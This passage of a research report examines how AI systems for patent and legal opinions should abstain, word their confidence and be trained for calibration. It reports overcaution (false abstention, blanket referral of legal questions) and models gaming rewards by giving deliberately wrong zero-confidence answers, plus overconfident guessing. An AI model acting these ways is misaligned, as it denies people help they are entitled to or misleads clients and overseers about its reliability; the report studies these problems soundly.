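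No later review will catch a mistake made at launch. If a full opinion costs $20,000 and a wrong clearance costs $2 million on average, k is 100 and the threshold is 0.99. No published test shows an AI system reaching that level on infringement, and even unanimous answers fell well short of it in the contract test described earlier. The launch decision should therefore go to an attorney, although the system can still do much of the preparation.

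These dollar figures are invented, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research. A company can still roughly estimate k from its attorney's fees and its own exposure, which is better than using a threshold the vendor chose for all its customers.

### What decision models return

To apply a threshold, a system needs a probability, and a new type of model supplies one with every answer. TypeSafe released the first of these decision models, Jev, in September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three kinds of question that a user can ask Jev about a document. Jev answers a yes-or-no question with a number from 0 to 1, a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option, and a rating question with a position on a scale. An attorney could submit a paragraph of prior art and ask for the probability that it discloses a filter within a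 tank.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". Jev writes no text, so it can't invent a case, but it can still choose the wrong one from a list.

Jev also gives each choice a confidence figure, which is easy to misread. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the figure is 0 when the options are equally likely and 1 when all the probability is on one of them. A reliable 55% forecast on a question with two options would therefore get a confidence near 0. A company that referred every low-confidence answer would also refer close forecasts it could have used.

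### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether decision models and ordinary chat models decline when the correct legal authority isn't among their options. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, with the citing court's summary of the holding (what the earlier court decided) removed. The model has to pick the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is correct, and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

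In the table, a wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was correct. False abstention means choosing "none" when the correct holding was one of the options.

| Model | Type | Wrong picks | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
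| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, partly because it declined so often. It wrongly declined in about a quarter of the items that included the right holding. Gemini made somewhat more wrong picks but wrongly declined far less often, and it had the best overall accuracy in this version of the test, 78% compared with Jev's 64%.

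The main advantage of the decision models is that a user can adjust them. Each returns a probability that none of the holdings is correct, and a firm can choose how high that probability must be before the system declines. These probabilities separated items with a correct holding from items without one fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.89. But adjustment did not make the decision models better than the best generative model. When pplx-decider was set to match Gemini's rate of false abstention, it recognized 58% of the items without a correct holding, compared with 62% for Gemini.

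Asking a generative model for its confidence was a poor substitute. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was correct. Its average stated confidence in those wrong picks was 91%, high enough to pass the threshold even for k = 10. Declining whenever stated confidence fell below 90% considerably reduced the wrong picks, but Demir points out that finding a cutoff that works requires cases with known answers.

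The models may have seen these court opinions in training. The strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four when given only the citation. But replacing the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 points, so the models mostly did not rely on recognizing the case.

Demir's results apply to patent opinions only indirectly. The study used cheaper models and ran the generative ones at their lowest reasoning settings. It tested one task, matching a citation to a holding, and did not test infringement or validity. An attorney could use the same format to ask which paragraph of a prior-art document discloses a claim element, with "none" as an option. However, nobody appears to have measured how often models choose the wrong answer to that question.

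Stronger models may still answer when they should decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Removing the correct answer from the options made them decline only 5 percentage points more often on average, and 11 at most. When the correct answer was present, the rate of declining ranged from 0% to 63% across models, so it depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

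### Checking one model with another

Demir also tested ways of pairing a generative model with a decision model. Under the veto policy, the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model gives "none" too high a probability. Under the agreement policy, it accepts an answer only when both models choose the same option, and sends the rest to a person. A third policy lets the decision model answer when it is confident and uses the generative model only for the rest, mainly to save money.

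The table shows the agreement policy's results for Gemini, with pplx-decider as the second model. The last three rows show k times the number of wrong citations, plus the number of unnecessary reviews (items sent to a person even though the correct holding was there).

| Per 100 items | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
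| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Total cost, k = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Total cost, k = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Total cost, k = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The second model halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to the computing bill. It is worth using if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review, which must be true of almost any legal work. For k = 10, the best policy for most pairs was even stricter, sending more than half the items to a person and cutting wrong citations to about 2% or less.

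The agreement policy may work less well on a full claim chart. *Pinocchio* (2026) used Jev to judge whether other models' answers to a wide range of questions were right. Jev's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for a checker trained for the task, and it did worst on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. A decision model is therefore better suited to checking one citation or one row of a chart than to checking a whole infringement analysis.

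The wording of the option to decline also matters. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) gave Jev the option to hand a question to a stronger model when it couldn't answer reliably, but Jev chose this for only 3 of the 40 questions it got wrong. In Demir's test, however, Jev often chose "none of these". A plausible explanation is that "none of these" describes the documents, while the hand-off option requires the model to judge its own ability. An option such as "the drawings don't show this feature" may therefore work better than "I'm not sure". Sending every answer below a confidence threshold to a stronger model generally worked better than offering the hand-off option.

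The models' confidence did not warn of errors that came from their input. When the 11 models worked from an out-of-date summary, 7 were, if anything, more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A patent system that works from an old summary of the prosecution history could also be confident in a wrong answer, so it should check the date of its sources before it applies any confidence threshold.

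Firms that can't send client material to an outside service could run such a check on their own computers. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to copy Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. Before this training, the model falsely abstained on 58% of items that had a correct holding, and its expected calibration error was 0.504. Afterwards it was about as accurate as Jev (64%), with similar rates of wrong picks and false abstention and a calibration error of 0.025. Training on the correct answers instead of Jev's probabilities raised accuracy to 75% but also raised wrong picks from 31% to 38%. The copy inherits Jev's mistakes, so firms would have to test it on their own work.

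### Whether reasoning helps

Training a model to reason before it answers can make it less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it, even on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite answer. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

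Later studies mostly agree that reasoning makes models worse at deciding when to decline. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning models they tested were worse at declining than both people and the same models without reasoning training. The models typically identified what information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning anyway. In *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), asking for step-by-step reasoning made decisions about whether to decline 2.6% less accurate on average. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 declined impossible or ambiguous robot instructions less often at higher reasoning settings.

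Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and none of the studies tests patent questions. A provider should measure how the reasoning setting affects its own system and, until it has, should not assume that a higher setting makes the system more cautious.

Prompting and training can partly correct models' tendency to answer even after noting that necessary information is missing. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call, with the rate for the first minutes left out. Models often mention the missing rate, then make one up and give an exact price. Qwen3-4B correctly declined only 47% of the unanswerable questions in the paper's test. A two-sentence instruction to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't raised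 this to 75%, with false abstention below 1%. Brief training on the payphone question alone raised it to 86%, with false abstention of 3%.

Such instructions can backfire when a question has an answer but the model may not know it. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain about factual questions. It answered only 29% of them and withheld more than half the answers it would have got right. They found this by making the model guess after each refusal, which is a good way for a provider to measure false abstention.

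Telling the model the penalty for an error worked better. Zong and colleagues' prompt offered one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and included some general principles about honesty. Under this scoring, declining is worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 0.70. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, including 81% of those it would have got right had it answered them all. But 36% of its answers were wrong, far more than if it had judged its confidence accurately and followed the rule. Having the model answer everything and then showing only its most confident 56% of answers did slightly better, with 32% wrong. A provider should therefore enforce the threshold in software and not rely on the prompt.

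### The dispute over refusing legal advice

A provider could avoid setting thresholds by having its system refer every legal question to a lawyer. Existing disclaimers, such as the one Claude gave Heppner, partly take this approach.

There is a good case for referring clients with patent questions to an attorney. As described earlier, an attorney's opinion protects the client legally in ways that a chatbot's answer mostly doesn't. An attorney will also ask about facts the client didn't know were important.

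But many people have no lawyer to be referred to. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases, 98% of tenants had no lawyer in 2013. A sole inventor or small workshop that receives a patent owner's letter may also be unable to pay for an opinion, although these figures do not cover patent disputes.

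Referring such a client to an attorney does far more harm than the attorney's fee would, because the client ends up with no advice at all. If going without advice is half as bad as getting a wrong answer, k is only 2, and the system should give the likelier answer and say how uncertain it is. Applying a large company's threshold to this client would protect the provider but harm the client.

Another reason for caution, from Lou and Shin, is that people without lawyers tend to leave out important facts or bury them in a long story, and are less able to notice when an answer is wrong. The system is therefore less likely to be right for the people who depend on it most. Asking for the missing facts, as Afane and colleagues' checklist does, would fix part of this problem, while refusing to help would not.

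A screening tool that refers every patent to an attorney is not much use to a large company either. The company's engineers already know that they can ask the patent department. They use the tool so that the attorneys can read 20 patents instead of 300, and referring all 300 saves the attorneys no work.

The system can often do most of the analysis without giving a conclusion. Suppose the owner of a workshop uploads a letter accusing its coffee machine of patent infringement. The system could compare the machine with each part of the patent claim, report that it has the tank, pump and heater, and explain that the answer depends on whether a filter in the lid is "within the tank". It could then ask for a drawing of the lid and write out the two questions worth an hour of an attorney's time. This makes the referral cheaper and more useful, although the provider may still face an allegation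 that its system practiced law, even if the system gives no conclusion.

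## How to word the conclusion so that the client reads it correctly

Even if the system correctly estimates a 34% chance that the coffee machine maker is liable, the client can misread a conclusion that expresses this chance in words, because readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase.

### What readers take "likely" and "should" to mean

The University of Virginia School of Law's *What's a "likely" legal outcome?* describes a hypothetical lawyer who estimates a client's chance of winning at about two-thirds, almost exactly the coffee machine maker's 66%. She follows usual practice and tells the client, "You'll likely win."

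A client may read a word like "likely" as a very different probability from the one the writer meant. *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find* (Fore, 2019) collects the research on such words. In one review of earlier studies, the average reading of "likely" ranged from 63% to 77%, and of "possible" from 27% to 55%. Individuals differ much more than averages do. In a group of Israeli expert forecasters, readings of the Hebrew word for "likely" ranged from 42% to 81%.

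Context also changes how people interpret words for probability. More than half the jurors in one survey said that a sexual offender with a 1% chance of reoffending was "likely" to do so, perhaps because the harm would be so serious. A manager who could lose a factory to an injunction may similarly read more danger into "possible" than one who could lose a minor feature.

Rothkopf (2018), in *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1*, asked lawyers and users of legal advice to put a percentage on ten stock phrases. Across 250 responses, estimates for "significant likelihood" ranged from below 25% to nearly 100%. Users of advice tended to give higher percentages than lawyers did. In Rothkopf's example, a lawyer means 55% by "good prospects" and the client hears 73%. Rothkopf runs a litigation funder that wants lawyers to use percentages, and this was an open online survey, so the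 exact figures deserve some caution. But if the direction is right, clients who read a vague, favorable phrase will tend to be more confident than the lawyers who wrote it.

Professionals also misread each other. Under a 1976 American Bar Association policy that Fore describes, a lawyer tells an auditor that a loss is "probable" only when the client's chance of winning is slight. In accounting standards, the word means "likely to occur". A lawyer who thought the client had a 66% chance of losing would therefore avoid a word that an accountant might well use.

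"Should" is no clearer, even among tax lawyers. The table shows the term for a 66% chance of success on Wood's scale, described earlier, and on four others that Fore compiled.

| Scale | "Should" starts at | What it calls 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 60% | Should |
| Lavoie | Just over 66.7% | More likely than not |
| Rothman | 70% | More likely than not |
| American Institute of CPAs | 70% | More likely than not |
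| Banoff and Lipton | 70% | More likely than not |

Fore reports that lawyers who write closing opinions for business deals increasingly treat "should" as equivalent to "would", so a finance lawyer might think a patent conclusion worded with "should" is nearly certain. An AI system has no good reason to use "should" in a patent conclusion.

### Putting a number beside the word

Some organizations try to solve the problem by assigning probability ranges to their words. Fore gives the scale that US intelligence agencies use, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. The coffee machine maker's 34% chance of liability would be "unlikely" on that scale (20% to 45%), but a "realistic possibility" on the one used by British defence intelligence (25% to 50%). A company would probably worry more if it read "realistic possibility".

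Readers often ignore or forget definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines terms such as "very likely" in its reports, but lay readers gave them more moderate meanings than the scientists intended, even after seeing the chart that converts the terms to probabilities. The European Commission once recommended in its guidelines that medicine leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affected 1% to 10% of patients. Participants in one study thought it meant 45%. Later versions of the guidelines dropped the recommended terms.

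Readers interpret a probability word more accurately when the number appears right beside it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) reports an experiment in which 924 people read statements that used the US intelligence terms, with the definitions shown in different ways. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, readers' interpretations matched the intended meaning about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a third when they saw no numbers. The other formats, which made readers click or hover to see the definition, helped little. A system should therefore write "likely (66%)" each time rather than rely on a glossary at the end of the opinion.

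### Whether a model's words match its confidence

A language model left to write its own conclusion also chooses its own hedges, and recent studies suggest that it chooses them inconsistently.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models against an easy standard. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it used the word consistently. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, Liu and Cohan sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

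These averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions of the same kind, with typical errors of 8 to 16 points. On different kinds of question, the errors rose to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. A patent opinion combines several kinds of question, so "probably" in the claim construction section may reflect a different level of confidence from "probably" in the prior art section.

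*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether models that reason at length do better. It scores how decisive each step of the written reasoning sounds, from 0 to 1, and compares this with three measures of the model's internal confidence, based on its hidden states, its token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated continuations.

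A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.67 for decisiveness on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and got 76% of the answers right. On much harder expert questions, it scored 0.68 for decisiveness but got 6% right. Cybersecurity Law & Strategy, a trade publication, compares such models to a junior associate who sounds equally confident in every memo, so the supervising lawyer can't tell which parts to check first.

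Training a model to reason made it sound more doubtful without making it less confident. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while its internal confidence, measured from its hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Prompts that asked models to express their confidence faithfully made their answers more accurate but barely changed how well their wording matched their confidence.

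Gani and colleagues scored the models' reasoning, which many clients never see, and mostly tested small or older models. Their three measures also gave conflicting results for the same text, so a model may not have a single level of confidence that its words could match. Even wording that matched the model's confidence perfectly would not help a client if the model were confident and wrong.

In the safest design, the system calculates the probability and ordinary software inserts the number and its defined word into a fixed sentence, so the model doesn't choose the wording of the conclusion. The model writes only the reasons, and the software can flag any stray "probably" or "clearly" in the conclusion.

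Another AI system reading the opinion is also more likely to preserve the intended probability if it is written as a number rather than in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 models convert 11 probability expressions into numbers. The models generally gave higher probabilities than people do, and the numbers for "possible" varied most. A manager who asks a chatbot to summarize an opinion could therefore get a stronger conclusion than the attorney wrote.

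### How readers respond to an AI system that admits doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which hedges made people rely less on wrong answers, but not by enough. The researchers asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

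| Group | Agreed with the AI system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | Saw none | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect. When the system was wrong and hedged in the first person, 52% of participants' answers were right, compared with 65% among people who had no AI system. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives providers a commercial reason to leave them out.

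Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to attribute the uncertainty to the system's own limits (21%, compared with 7%), and less likely to attribute it to conflicting information or a hard question (41%, compared with 52%). This fits the distinction between analysis confidence and outcome probability. A client can tell from "a court could read this term either way" that the question is close, and from "we did not search Japanese patents" that the analysis has a gap, but "I'm not sure" could mean either.

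*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing, because the explanations sounded much the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

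Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is a problem for patent opinions, which are long by nature. The opinion should give its numerical estimate and the main condition on it first, so that the client reads them before the claim chart can raise their confidence.

Readers were better at judging a model's answers when the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's confidence. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they lacked the expertise to find better ones. A manager who learns that an infringement conclusion is doubtful also lacks that expertise, so the opinion has to include advice on what to do next.

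Research suggests that percentages need explaining too. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which some chatbot users took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. In the experiment that followed, with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators had a small effect on how people saw the answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

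A client could easily misread "66% confidence" in a patent opinion in all these ways. They are much less likely to misread "a 66% chance that a court would find the company not liable", because it says which event the probability refers to.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI system more often. Marking it on the relationships in an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Coloring each row of a claim chart by confidence might discourage an attorney from opening the drawings, at least for rows marked as high confidence.

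Explaining the uncertainty may not help much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Adding an explanation of the uncertainty did not change their confidence.

Most of these participants were answering general or medical questions with little at stake. Clients with money at risk might read more carefully, but *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, found that most did not verify AI legal advice before acting on it. It also found that the form of the advice made it more credible. Such readers will probably miss a warning in an appendix.

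### Word, number, range or scenarios

The coffee machine maker's lawyer could put the same conclusion in four ways:

- **Word:** "The company will likely avoid liability."
- **Number:** "The chance of liability is 34%."
- **Range:** "The chance of liability is between 20% and 49%."
- **Scenarios:** "The chance of liability is 49% if a court reads 'within the tank' to include the lid, and 11% if it does not."

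Words such as "likely" feel natural to lawyers and clients, and they don't suggest more precision than the analysis has. They also protect the author because, as Fore notes, vague advice is hard to second-guess after a bad outcome. But a client can't use "likely" to calculate the expected value of a claim for $10 million in damages.

With a number, the client can do that calculation, and the provider can later compare the forecast with the result. Rothkopf adds that choosing a number makes lawyers think harder about their forecasts. Balance Legal Capital, Rothkopf's firm, says that estimates for complex commercial litigation should go outside the 35% to 65% range only tentatively and for good reasons. The coffee machine maker's 66% is just outside that range, and a provider whose system often reports 95% would need to justify those estimates.

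The usual objection to giving a number is that readers may take "34%" as more scientific than it is. A 10-point error in one of the estimates behind this figure could move it by up to 5 points, so the difference between 34% and 36% means nothing. Writing "about one in three" beside the number shows that it is approximate. Some readers also struggle with percentages. Fore cites a finding that almost a quarter of college-educated adults don't know which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the highest risk. A 34% chance of losing can also sound worse than a 66% chance of winning, so the opinion should state both.

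Attorneys' more practical objection is that the patent owner may one day read the document and use the number to argue willfulness. That risk is real, but vague wording doesn't remove it, since "significant risk" may sound worse to a jury than 34%. Having counsel direct the analysis, as discussed earlier, protects the company better than vague wording does. An attorney could also give the number only in conversation, but then the company would have weaker evidence of what it believed, and nobody could check the forecast later.

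A range shows that the inputs are rough. The 20% to 49% range comes from moving the three main estimates 10 points in the same direction. It doesn't show how likely the true figure is to fall inside it, and an optimistic manager may remember only the 20%. Fore quotes advice to treat an unexplained range as its midpoint, which here is 34.5%, so the client ends up close to the single estimate it started with. Teigen (2022) adds in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that words and ranges convey more than the strength of an expectation, including information about the situation in which someone gives them. A client might take a wide range as a sign of careless work when the question is close.

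Scenarios are the most useful format when the result depends mainly on one issue. They show the client which ruling to wait for and which part of its plan to redesign. A client may still rely on the scenario it prefers, so each needs its own probability. The number of scenarios also grows quickly. Three disputed terms with two readings each produce eight.

For most patent conclusions, the best choice is one number followed by scenarios for the most important issue. No published experiment appears to have compared these formats on patent clients. A provider can test the wording by showing the conclusion to a few dozen engineers and managers and asking them what chance of liability it gives. If many of them are more than a few percentage points off, the wording needs revision.

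### Three versions of the coffee machine conclusion

An overconfident conclusion might read:

> The machine does not infringe the patent. Its filter is in the lid, not within the tank. In any event, an earlier machine with a filter in its lid makes the claim invalid. The company can proceed with the launch.

The second sentence relies on the narrow reading of the claim and the third relies on the broad one, which is the mistake described earlier. Each sentence sounds reasonable, but a reader would probably put the chance of liability below 10%, when it is 34%.

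A conclusion can also hedge until it is useless:

> A court could find infringement, but there are strong arguments on both sides. Patent litigation is unpredictable, and the outcome may depend on claim construction, the prior art and other factors. This analysis may be incomplete and is not legal advice. The company should consult a qualified attorney before making any decision.

None of this is false, but almost all of it would apply to any other product and patent. The client still doesn't know whether the risk is 5% or 70%, or what to ask the attorney.

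A good conclusion is longer than either, but every sentence is about this machine or this search:

> If the patent owner sues over the current design and the case reaches judgment, there is about a one in three chance (34%) that the company is liable and a two in three chance (66%) that it is not. The main dispute is whether a filter in the lid is "within the tank". We think a court would probably (60%) say that it is. The chance of liability would be 49% if the court says so and 11% if it does not. These figures cover one US patent. We searched US utility patents in force on December 1, 2026, but not design patents or unpublished applications. Allowing for a 10% chance that we missed another relevant patent, the total risk is about 37%. Finding an earlier machine that matches the claim more closely would lower the risk. Moving the filter to the spout would cut the risk under this patent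 to about 5%. Before ordering tooling, we recommend asking the engineers what that change would cost and asking a patent attorney to check our reading of "within the tank".

The client can use this version to decide whether to redesign. If liability would cost $15 million, moving the filter would cut the expected damages under the known patent from $5.1 million to $750,000, so the redesign is worth paying for if it costs less than about $4.35 million. The client could not have worked out that figure from either of the other versions.

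## How to train a model to report honest confidence

Even a carefully worded estimate of 34% misleads the client if the model is overconfident. Developers can reduce overconfidence by changing what they reward in training. The mathematics is fairly simple, but finding enough patent outcomes to train on is much harder.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

When an exam gives no marks for a blank answer, students can improve their score by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers grade language models the same way. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth offered partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a made-up claim.

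Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that declines when unsure, and developers who pick models by score will pick the one that guesses.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human feedback also teaches models to sound confident whether or not they are right, because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Clients who rated draft patent opinions might well share that preference.

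### Scoring with a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has a chance p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

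This is the earlier rule for referring questions to an attorney, written as a test score. If an error costs k times as much as a referral, the confidence target is 1 − 1/k and the penalty for a wrong answer is k − 1.

Stating the target matters because the larger the penalty for wrong answers, the less often a model should answer to score well. A model given the target can adapt, answering a question when the target is 0.5 and declining the same question when it is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such targets, since a few special tests would not outweigh the leaderboards that reward guessing. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not train a model this way.

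### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A confidence target tells a model when to answer, but a patent client also needs a number. The Brier score described earlier gives the model a reason to report that number honestly. Suppose a conclusion has a true chance p of being right and the model reports q. The average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's report. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so an honest report has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The coffee machine's maker has a 66% chance of avoiding liability, so the average penalty is 0.22 for reporting 66% and 0.31 for reporting 95%.

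A reward for correctness alone does not train a model to report honest confidence. If the model states its confidence as a separate number, the reward does not depend on that number. If its confidence is the probability with which it picks an answer, the reward pushes it toward certainty. If "not liable" has a 66% chance of being correct, a model that picks it with probability u, and "liable" otherwise, is right on average 0.66u + 0.34(1 − u) of the time, or 0.34 + 0.32u. This is highest when u is 1, so training would push the model's confidence to 100% when it should be 66%.

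*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument with a 70% case. It adds that the two rewards lead to the same result if every question has a definite answer and the model can learn all the answers. Neither condition holds for forecasts of court decisions.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The average penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This penalty is zero when p is 0 as well as when p is 1.

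*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to report honest confidence by giving it one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared error of its stated confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average squared error is smallest when the model states p as its confidence. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true chance that it is right.

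Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, with one or both paragraphs removed from some questions. The table compares the model before and after training, on the trained task and six other question sets. Lower calibration error is better.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
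|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the calibration term almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

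On the other tasks, though, the new reward left a calibration error of 0.21, seven times as high as on the trained task. The model's confidence figures for contradictory answers also often added up to more than 100%. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with a Brier reward on trivia had a calibration error of about 0.16 on trivia and 0.33 on school mathematics. A provider therefore can't assume that a model calibrated on general questions will be calibrated on patents.

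The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may transfer better. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC on the other tasks was 0.68 with the calibration term and 0.50 with the correctness reward. Gao and colleagues used a proper scoring rule on the model's answer probabilities instead of on a written confidence figure. When they chose cutoffs using the known answers, their four small models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions at a 20% error rate than models trained for correctness. The models also separated right answers from wrong ones better on two new tasks, but both resembled the training tasks. Accuracy sometimes fell on tasks that involved checking mathematical answers.

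If ranking transfers to patents, a provider could start with a model trained on many general questions and use its few patent outcomes mainly to correct the probabilities.

### When the reward makes a model give up

Giving calibration more weight than accuracy can go wrong, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They compared reward functions on three small models and several question sets. The table gives Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on questions like those Damani and colleagues used, where q is again the stated confidence.

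| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

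With a double Brier term, an honest answer with probability p of being correct scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model does better by giving one when p is below 0.5. With the logarithmic score, the same is true when p is below about 0.65. Some of the trained models did write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

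The double Brier reward cut accuracy by 16% on the easy questions and 54% on the hard ones. An AI system for patent opinions with this fault would lose the most accuracy on hard questions, where clients need it most. The effect also varied between sets of mathematics problems, from barely any change in accuracy on one to a drop to almost zero on another, so a provider has to test the reward on its own questions.

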